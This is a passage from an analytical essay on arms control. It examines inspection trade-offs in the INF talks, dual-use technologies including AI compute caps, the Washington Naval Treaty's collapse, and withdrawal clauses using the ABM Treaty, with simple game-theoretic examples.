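*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same change differently. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but Soviet space rockets and missiles were hard to tell apart because they used the same boosters and launch facilities. Later the Soviet Union moved its missiles into underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground. Analysts could then learn much more from the same photograph. Coe and Vaynman mention a third explanation in a footnote, which is that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles in 1964 and a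 freeze would have kept it behind. Satellites, rockets and the balance of forces all changed between the two negotiations, so we can't tell from comparing them which change mattered most.

Satellites were not enough to monitor the missiles covered by the INF talks, because these were smaller and their launchers could move at night. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed, but the second, from 1985 to 1987, produced a treaty with inspections.

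For a time the United States held that inspectors should be able to go anywhere at any time. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The inspectors might also have seen stealth technology and advanced radar. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

The negotiators ended up with something narrower. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two looked alike, and their first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister and revealed little else. Both governments knew that this would miss some violations. (The Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres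 larger than allowed.)

Mikhail Gorbachev and his advisers had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, because they believed the military was mostly hiding waste and disorder. In a Politburo debate about conventional forces in August 1986, Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. By the following spring, Gorbachev was proposing inspections more intrusive than the United States would accept.

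The trade-off clearly shaped the inspection rules in the final treaty, but it is less clear that it caused the talks to fail in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Much of the evidence of American doubts about inspections dates from 1987, when the Soviet Union might actually have accepted them. Before that, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it could not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

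### How far the cases go

The archives show that officials on both sides understood the trade-off early on. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would expose more American secrets, then assessed which side would learn more. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets, so it did not reject inspectors on principle.

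This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman picked their cases for variety, not at random, and they already knew how the negotiations had ended when they judged how severe the trade-off was. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also give espionage as its reason for refusing. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important cases but doesn't show that the trade-off caused the spending.

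Many scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who block agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how much monitoring is enough, and that without the trade-off between transparency and security, a government could accept as much monitoring as the hawks wanted. This is a reasonable answer for hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not for those who want the weapons anyway and use verification as an excuse.

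The INF talks also complicate Coe and Vaynman's argument. The Soviet generals were partly protecting their own positions, and a deal became possible once the politicians overruled them. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a reassessment of the trade-off, but it could equally be called domestic politics.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political change makes a state less sure what its rival wants. Rivals who are 90 percent sure that the other would cheat won't bother with an agreement. If a new leader or public unrest lowers that to 50 percent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive inspections. States that trusted each other and relied on informal understandings respond to new doubts by writing those understandings down and adding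 light monitoring, such as exchanging reports.

Uncertainty about a rival's intentions after political change could explain why states accept burdensome inspections at some times and not at others. In September 1987, with the INF treaty nearly finished, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. On Vaynman's account, their doubts probably helped, because a few years earlier they would have been sure that the Soviets did not. But Gorbachev turned out to be a genuine reformer, so the INF case can't show how much was due to uncertainty and how much to a leader who wanted a deal. Political change is also much more common than arms control, so it is usually not enough to produce an agreement. And it can end agreements as well as start them, as the American exits from the Paris Agreement show.

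### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual use" does little to distinguish one technology from another, and they look at two properties instead. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would see.

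They apply this to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: deals possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: almost no deals |

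Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders can't judge its purpose without going inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry. In the 1960s West German officials worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

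Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by then both armed forces and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

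The pattern is suggestive, but the categories leave room for judgment. Vaynman and Volpe decided themselves when a technology had moved from one category to another, and they date missiles' move into the most favourable category to around 1970, just before SALT I. Only two of the 29 cases are in that category, so there is little evidence for the prediction that it offers the best prospects.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and governments won't want to reveal algorithms that they use everywhere. They suggest agreeing on how states may use such technologies instead of which ones they may possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Their data can't settle whether a compute cap would work, because the data leave out components such as microprocessors. A cap would be easier to check in one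 respect, because it would also restrict civilian AI, so inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a large training run was military.

### Inspections that reveal less

An outside body could inspect and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail. Better satellites and sensors can make some inspections unnecessary.

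Negotiators can also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed for a bomb. Critics saw this as a serious gap, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections of those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included them. In their model, imperfect monitoring can be enough if it still deters cheating.

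## When the balance of power moves: the Washington Naval Treaty

Inspectors who can verify that a state is keeping an agreement today still can't tell whether it will accept the same terms in ten years, when it may be strong enough to demand better ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative sizes of five battle fleets. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain, but announced in 1934 that it would no longer do so.

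### The promise a rising state can't make

A state that is gaining strength can promise to keep to today's terms, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better ones, and nobody can hold it to the promise. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that a declining state that foresees this may do better to fight while it is still strong, although both sides would prefer a deal they could rely on. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preemptive attacks.

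The deal survives the current period if

(the most the rising state can give its rival now) + δ × (what the rival could secure next period) ≥ (what the rival could secure by acting now).

Let the discount factor δ be 0.9, and let the two states divide a total of 1 in every period. A conflict settles their shares for good but reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on. If the declining state would win a share of 0.7 today, starting a conflict now gives it 0.6 a period, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The rising state can give it at most 1 this period, the full amount.

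| Declining state's share next period | What it could secure then | Value of waiting | Value of acting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 | 6 | Deal breaks |
| 0.67 | 0.57/0.1 = 5.7 | 1 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 6.13 | 6 | Deal survives |

The deal breaks if the share falls from 0.7 to below about 0.66 in one period. It would survive a fall to 0.4 spread over ten periods, at 0.03 a period, because a slow decline gives the rising state time to compensate its rival.

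These figures follow Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes all the offers and leaves its rival no better off than a conflict would. Powell allows the rising state to offer more, but it still won't accept less than it could win by fighting. After the fall to 0.4, that is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5, half of the 10 available. The declining state can then expect at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the deal breaks under Powell's assumption too. The results can differ for middling shifts, such as a fall to 0.5, which breaks the deal on Fearon's assumption but might not on Powell's.

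The declining state in this model fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. (Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.) Better monitoring would not solve the problem, because both sides in the model already know each other's strength and aims perfectly.

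A rising state may avoid a conflict by giving up some of its new strength, for example through a treaty that limits arms.

### The 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States was the rising naval power and was building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) capped the total tonnage of each party's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

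| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three figures are in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years.

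This treaty made its parties destroy ships, whereas many arms treaties only forbid what nobody was going to build. The scrapping lists give an age of zero for 13 American and six Japanese capital ships, meaning they were unfinished. Japan also gave up eight more that were planned but not begun. Some of these ships might never have been completed anyway, since legislatures wanted to save money after the war, but it is hard to believe that all three governments would have stopped at once without a treaty.

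Japan's delegates had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading their instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. In return, Japan got an agreement among the three Pacific powers not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would have had no strong base within thousands of miles, so Japan could still hope to win in its own waters with 60 percent of the tonnage.

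### Competition moves to cruisers

Ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count toward the treaty's totals, so a party could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could afford. The American delegation had wanted to extend the ratios to these smaller ships, but Britain and France refused. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the parties' maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship.

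Navies soon began to compete in cruisers built up to the limit, as the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* describes. (A compute cap could have a similar effect, since Finke expects AI developers to keep making progress through better algorithms and training data.) A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to cap cruisers too, but failed. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

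The parties tried again in London in 1930. By then the Depression had strained every government's finances, and Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, attributes the agreement to that strain and to a general determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva. The London Naval Treaty extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and divided cruisers into heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with smaller guns.

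| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (number) | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan got better terms than in 1922: it was allowed two-thirds as many heavy cruisers as the United States and 70 percent of the American light cruiser tonnage. The United States also agreed not to complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, so until then Japan could have 12 to America's 15. The treaty was due to expire on 31 December 1936, and the parties had to meet in 1935 to negotiate a new one, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand.

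### Japan gives notice

Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the London terms over the objections of the Japanese naval staff. In November 1930 a nationalist shot him, and he died of his wounds the next year. In 1931 the army seized Manchuria without the government's permission. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai. Over the next two years, the navy forced out several of the admirals who had supported the treaties.

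In talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded an end to the ratios. The United States and Britain refused. Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would last until the end of 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from one party would end it for all five. Japan asked the others to join it in giving notice, but none agreed.

Japan gave notice alone on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, as UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, an official record of dates, confirms. It had been in force since 17 August 1923, a little over 13 years. (Finke dates the notice to the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than 13 years after signing.)

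In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador in Washington said that his government wanted to replace the ratios and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. He said it had no intention of enlarging its navy. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) regretted Japan's decision but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

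The treaty required a conference within a year of the notice, and the parties met in London in December 1935. Japan walked out the next month, when the others again rejected equality. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. Japan refused even a limit on gun size. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

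### How much the cheating mattered

Several parties broke the limits while the treaty was in force. The American carriers and Japanese cruiser mentioned earlier were overweight, and Italy built a class of heavy cruisers that exceeded 11,000 tons, when the limit was 10,000. The US Navy justified its carriers' extra weight with a clause that let existing battleships gain up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack.

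France committed the largest violation. It was already building more new battleships than the treaty allowed when it started another of 35,000 tons in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired. That ship equalled a fifth of France's total allowance. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had made its own naval agreement with Germany in 1935. That agreement let Germany, which was not a party to the Washington treaty, build a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage, far more than the Treaty of Versailles allowed.

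These violations had some military value, because an extra 1,000 or 2,000 tons could make a cruiser better in a fight. But the totals were small. Equality with the United States would have given Japan another 210,000 tons of capital ships, six times the size of the new French battleship. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty knew spies could miss a small excess in tonnage but was not very worried, because spies would notice a large one. Japan did not mention cheating when it gave its reasons for leaving. Stricter inspections therefore probably would not have saved the treaty.

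### Power and ambition

A common explanation is that the ratio no longer matched Japan's power or ambitions. The ambition part is clearly right. Japan had taken Manchuria since the last treaty, and *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934) reported that some Japanese officers and nationalists wanted to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, one step at a time.

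A shift in power is harder to fit to this case. In the model, a rising state gains from every year of peace, so if Japan was rising, it should have waited. Monteiro and Debs (2018) make this objection to the models of Fearon and Powell in *An Economic Theory of War*, because Japan was weak and rising and still went to war. The model also has declining states act first, but here those would be the United States and Britain, which wanted to keep the treaty.

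Japan was arguably also about to decline. For years the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the treaty ratio provided for. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach the limits. Japan could then expect its advantage to disappear, much like the declining state's share in the first row of the table.

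But leaving the treaty was a poor response to that danger. In the model, acting early secures a share permanently, whereas Japan's notice of withdrawal secured nothing and freed the United States, with its much larger economy, to build as many ships as it liked and fortify its Pacific islands. Grew doubted that Japan could afford a race. By his figures, the army and navy already took about 47 percent of the national budget, and the government's debt would soon nearly equal a year's national income. He wrongly predicted that Japan would seek a compromise once American shipyards had built up to the treaty limits, but his doubts about the cost were reasonable.

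Grew also thought that Japanese policy rested on a belief that the United States would never build up to treaty strength. If he was right, the two sides disagreed about their future strength, whereas in Fearon's and Powell's models of shifting power they agree about it. Japanese leaders may have expected to gain equality easily. But Grew was arguing for a larger American fleet, so he had a reason to stress this point.

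The commitment problem fits Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor better than it fits Japan's 1934 notice that it would leave the treaty. In 1940 Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the fleet that Japan could not match. Japan attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were finished.

It also helps explain why the United States and Britain didn't offer Japan a better ratio to keep it in the treaty. Warships are a source of bargaining power, so a state that makes concessions on them will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. With the ban on new bases still in place, equal tonnage would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

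According to Powell, if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a concession is certain to cause a breakdown only if it shifts the odds of victory by at least about 11 percentage points at once. Smaller concessions, such as those in the London treaty, may be safe. But Japan's navy was asking to raise its battleship tonnage from 60 percent of America's to 100 percent.

### Domestic politics

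The change in who made decisions in Tokyo better explains the timing. Japanese governments had accepted inferior ratios in 1922 and 1930, when the American economy was also several times larger than Japan's. By 1934 a civilian who compromised with the Americans risked his life. Grew had heard of a plot that November by young officers and military cadets to assassinate senior officials. He couldn't confirm it, but he considered the moderates too weak to take back control. The decision to leave was also popular. Papers Past's *Denounced by Japan*, a news report from Tokyo, describes great rejoicing and says senior naval officers radioed the news to every squadron and base.

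In Powell's model of domestic factions, this can prevent a deal that would benefit the country. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If it acted as one, it would accept any settlement that gave it at least 0.45 of the stakes, and its rival would concede up to 0.55. But suppose the ruling faction takes 80 percent of whatever the state gets and the other faction gets the rest. If the ruling faction has a 40 percent chance of keeping power after a settlement and an 80 percent chance after a victory, it won't settle for less than about 0.7. That is more than the rival would concede, so no agreement is possible, although both countries would be better off with one.

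The comparison is loose, because Japan in 1934 was choosing whether to leave a treaty, not whether to go to war. But the navy's hard-liners stood to gain from a confrontation. They had made opposition to the ratios their cause, and an arms race would bring them ships and promotions even if it left Japan less secure.

Some Japanese admirals had opposed the ratio from the start, so domestic politics can't be the whole explanation. They gained influence partly through events abroad, including the Depression, the success in Manchuria and the slow pace of American building. They also benefited because 5:5:3 was easy to present to the public as an insult.

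### A success for its term

There is a strong case that the treaty succeeded on battleships. It stopped an expensive race before the race had properly begun, and for more than a decade the great powers spent less on large warships. Coe and Vaynman credit it with this but note that other kinds of arming continued. No country had promised to keep the ratios beyond 1936, and Japan remained bound by them for two years after giving notice that it would withdraw.

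However, some of the money went into cruisers, and the treaty's negotiators had hoped for something more lasting than a pause. Under the definition used here, the treaty did not collapse while it was in force, because it kept restraining the fleets it was meant to restrain, but the parties failed to replace it. Article XXI allowed any party that thought its security had changed to call a conference to adjust the terms. But the other parties had to agree to any amendment, and they would not give Japan the equality it wanted.

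## Leaving lawfully: the ABM Treaty and the design of exit clauses

Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving two years' notice, and nobody disputed its right to leave. The United States similarly left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. That treaty had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles for almost thirty years. Both countries relied on withdrawal clauses. Scholars disagree about whether such clauses weaken agreements or help states to make them.

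### What the law allows

The United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers four main ways out.

| Article | Ground for leaving | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | The treaty's own terms, or the consent of all parties | The party must meet any conditions the treaty sets |
| 56 | The treaty has no exit clause, but the parties meant to allow exit or the treaty's nature implies it | Twelve months' notice |
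| 60 | Another party's material breach | If there are many parties, all the others must agree to end the treaty |
| 62 | A fundamental change of circumstances | The change must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the party's consent and radically transform its remaining obligations |

A material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A party that relies on breach or changed circumstances must normally notify the other parties and wait three months. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

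Article 56 was a compromise. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), one of the lawyers who prepared the convention thought states should generally not be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Another, Humphrey Waldock, wanted to sort treaties by type, and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The final text left the question open, so a government that wants to be sure it can leave an arms treaty needs an exit clause.

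The usual clause in arms control lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Under Article XV of the ABM Treaty, a party also had to describe those events and give six months' notice. The leaving state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, as Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties*, and nobody can overrule it. Most treaties, including the Paris Agreement, don't require a party to give a reason for leaving.

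Unlike cheating, lawful exit is public and breaks no promise, so the other parties have no right to penalise it under the treaty. It ends a state's future obligations but doesn't excuse earlier violations.

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. When President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end treaties. A federal judge dismissed a similar suit over the ABM Treaty in 2002. According to Helfer, the conventional view is that the president may act alone, at least when the withdrawal is valid under international law. Congress has sometimes tried to stop presidents from doing so. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act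 of Congress.

### Why limit a defence?

A ban on missile defences made sense during the Cold War because each side relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of the other's. A defence that can stop 80 warheads is almost useless against a full attack, since 920 would still get through. But if its owner strikes first, the victim has only 100 warheads left, and only 20 would get through. The defence is most useful to the side that attacks first, so in a crisis both sides have more reason to attack.

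The other side can respond by building more weapons. In this invented example, to get 100 warheads through after a surprise attack, it would need 180 to survive and therefore 1,800 at the start. A defence against 80 warheads thus gives it a reason to build 800 more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the treaty recognised this link between defensive and offensive weapons.

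*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a Nixon administration divided over this reasoning. The State Department and the arms control agency considered missile defences dangerous. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that the United States could build much better ones than the Soviet Union and wanted to use that advantage. They proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites, but in August 1969 its first phase passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they supported a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level of defences.

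### The 1972 terms

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned missile defence of a whole country. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side would use its own satellites and other technology to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. A joint commission would discuss any doubts about compliance.

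The treaty required the United States to abandon a site it had begun building in Montana, according to a letter to Nixon from the U.S. Department of State (1972). In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. It shut that site down in 1976, after a few months of operation.

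According to Maurer, Pentagon officials and Nixon's national security staff insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation and American supporters of a permanent ban thought unnecessary. The treaty also allowed research on new defences. Laird and his allies could therefore see the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology and politics were ready.

The American delegation had also warned that the United States might leave if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty even though they had reached no such agreement by 1977 and the fuller treaty they signed in 1979 never entered into force.

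### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because one in the interior could help guide a national missile defence. This one faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

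The radar's more likely purpose was to fill a gap in the Soviet warning system, and building it on the remote northern coast would have been much harder and more expensive. It still violated the treaty. The United States could have claimed a material breach and tried to end the treaty. Instead it stayed in and pressed the Soviets by refusing to sign new strategic agreements. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet government dismantled it over the next few years.

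The United States also pushed the treaty's limits. In 1985, the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed it to test new kinds of space-based defence, although the State Department had described a ban on such tests in its 1972 letter. Congress resisted and the technology was not ready, so the reinterpretation never led to a space-based defence.

### From the Soviet collapse to the American exit

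When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the treaty lost one of its two parties. In 1997 the United States agreed with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine that those four would take the Soviet Union's place. They also agreed on how to distinguish the banned defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. President Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate, where they would have faced strong opposition.

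North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, and the following year the US Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a limited system. Russia refused, and Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He argued in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty hindered the government's efforts to protect Americans. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States cited as extraordinary events the efforts of some states and other groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. It added in the notice that some of these groups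 had recently shown they were willing to use such weapons against the United States. This was presumably a reference to the attacks of 11 September, but the attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. The concern about North Korean missiles was more relevant.

In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but acknowledged that the United States had the right to do so. He said it did not threaten Russia, which had weapons that could get through missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

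### What the exit caused

The clearest consequence was that the United States could build a national missile defence. Work on a site in Alaska started within days, and the first interceptors were in their silos in 2004. By 2017 there were 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had permitted 100, but it confined them to North Dakota and banned a defence of the whole country.

On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That 1993 treaty would have cut each country's strategic warheads to 3,000–3,500 and banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The American exit directly prompted the announcement, since Russia had ratified START II in 2000 on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. But START II was already stalled and had never entered into force. Russia also wanted the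 United States to ratify the 1997 agreements first, and Clinton had not sent them to the Senate.

The immediate arms race some critics had feared did not happen. In May 2002, after the United States had given notice but before it left, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads to 1,700–2,200 each by the end of 2012. Both arsenals continued to shrink. The lasting loss was the ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia kept its old missiles of this kind and began deploying a new type in 2010.

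The exit's role in Russia's later weapons is harder to judge. In March 2018 Putin presented several new systems, including a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He said they were a response to the American exit and the defences that followed. In October 2025 he announced successful tests of the cruise missile and the torpedo.

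The designs make this explanation plausible, because a cruise missile can fly around a defence and a torpedo avoids it altogether. But Soviet engineers had started work on the glider in the 1980s, when the treaty was in force and Reagan was promising a shield in space. Russia would also have needed the new heavy missile that Putin presented in the same speech, because it was a replacement for a Soviet one. Putin had good reason to play down the exit in 2001, when he was seeking better relations with Washington, and to emphasise it in 2018, less than three weeks before an election. The 44 American interceptors could not have stopped an attack by Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russia's more serious concern was that the United States might build many more interceptors.

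Earlier administrations had designed the national missile defence to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including major powers. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty banned. In May 2025 Trump estimated the cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over twenty years. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan as destabilising. The 2002 exit made Golden Dome lawful but did not cause it, since the United States went more than twenty years without building interceptors in space. If the treaty had still been in force, Trump would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal first,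 and Russia could have used that time to bargain or prepare.

### Do exit clauses weaken treaties?

Critics argue that exit clauses make leaving too easy. A state can join while restraint is convenient and leave as soon as it isn't. Other states know this, so they have less reason to spend money on complying or to destroy weapons they might need again.

Helfer accepts that this is a risk but compares an exit clause to insurance. If a treaty turns out badly, a party can leave, so more states should be willing to join, and they may be willing to promise more. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) also see withdrawal clauses as an incentive to join. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that they found such clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none, so states don't include the clause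 automatically. Most of these treaties had only two parties, however, and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

A simple example shows when each side is right. Two states are considering a treaty that would benefit each of them by 2 a year. For each state, independently, there is a 30 percent chance that the treaty will turn out badly and cost it L a year instead. Without an exit clause, the treaty is worth

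0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × L = 1.4 − 0.3L.

Now suppose that either state can leave immediately, which ends the treaty for both and gives each of them 0. The treaty then survives only if it turns out well for both, so it is worth

0.7 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.98.

The exit clause makes the treaty more attractive if L is above 1.4. If L is 6, a permanent treaty is worth −0.4 and neither state would sign it, but both would sign one with an exit clause. If L is 1, the permanent treaty is worth 1.1, and the clause makes it worse because each state worries more about losing its partner than about getting stuck. The example assumes that states keep permanent promises however large L is. In reality, a state with a large L might break the treaty, which strengthens the case for a clause.

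Notice periods can discourage some opportunism. In the two-state game described earlier, a state that cheats secretly gets 5 until the other side notices. A state that gives notice and keeps complying gets 3 during the notice period and 1 after the treaty ends. It gains by leaving only if having no treaty has become worth more than 3 to it, so lawful exit doesn't offer the gain that makes cheating attractive. This argument is weaker when a treaty has many parties, because the others may carry on without the state that leaves, as they did under Kyoto.

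Notice also protects the remaining party only if it gives that party enough time to respond. Six months was plenty for missile defence, which took years to build. Finke suggests four months for a compute cap, because developers can build data centres quickly. According to Helfer, the most common notice periods are twelve and six months. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) cites earlier theoretical work predicting that exit clauses, especially those with long notice periods, would help environmental treaties attract members.

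States may also disagree about how easy it should be to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become stronger will often demand either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins. A treaty that is hard to leave could keep such a state from using its future strength to get better terms.

### Would the United States have stayed without Article XV?

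If exit clauses make defection cheap, then removing Article XV should have made the United States more likely to stay. Its other legal options were poor. Russia had refused even to amend the treaty. The Soviet Union had repaired the Krasnoyarsk violation long before, and under the Vienna Convention a state can lose the right to invoke a breach if it continues to accept the treaty. It would also have been hard to argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. More countries had missiles, but the treaty required the same restraint from the United States in 2001 as in 1972. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, and the ABM Treaty is older than the convention's entry into force, so the argument would have been about customary law.)

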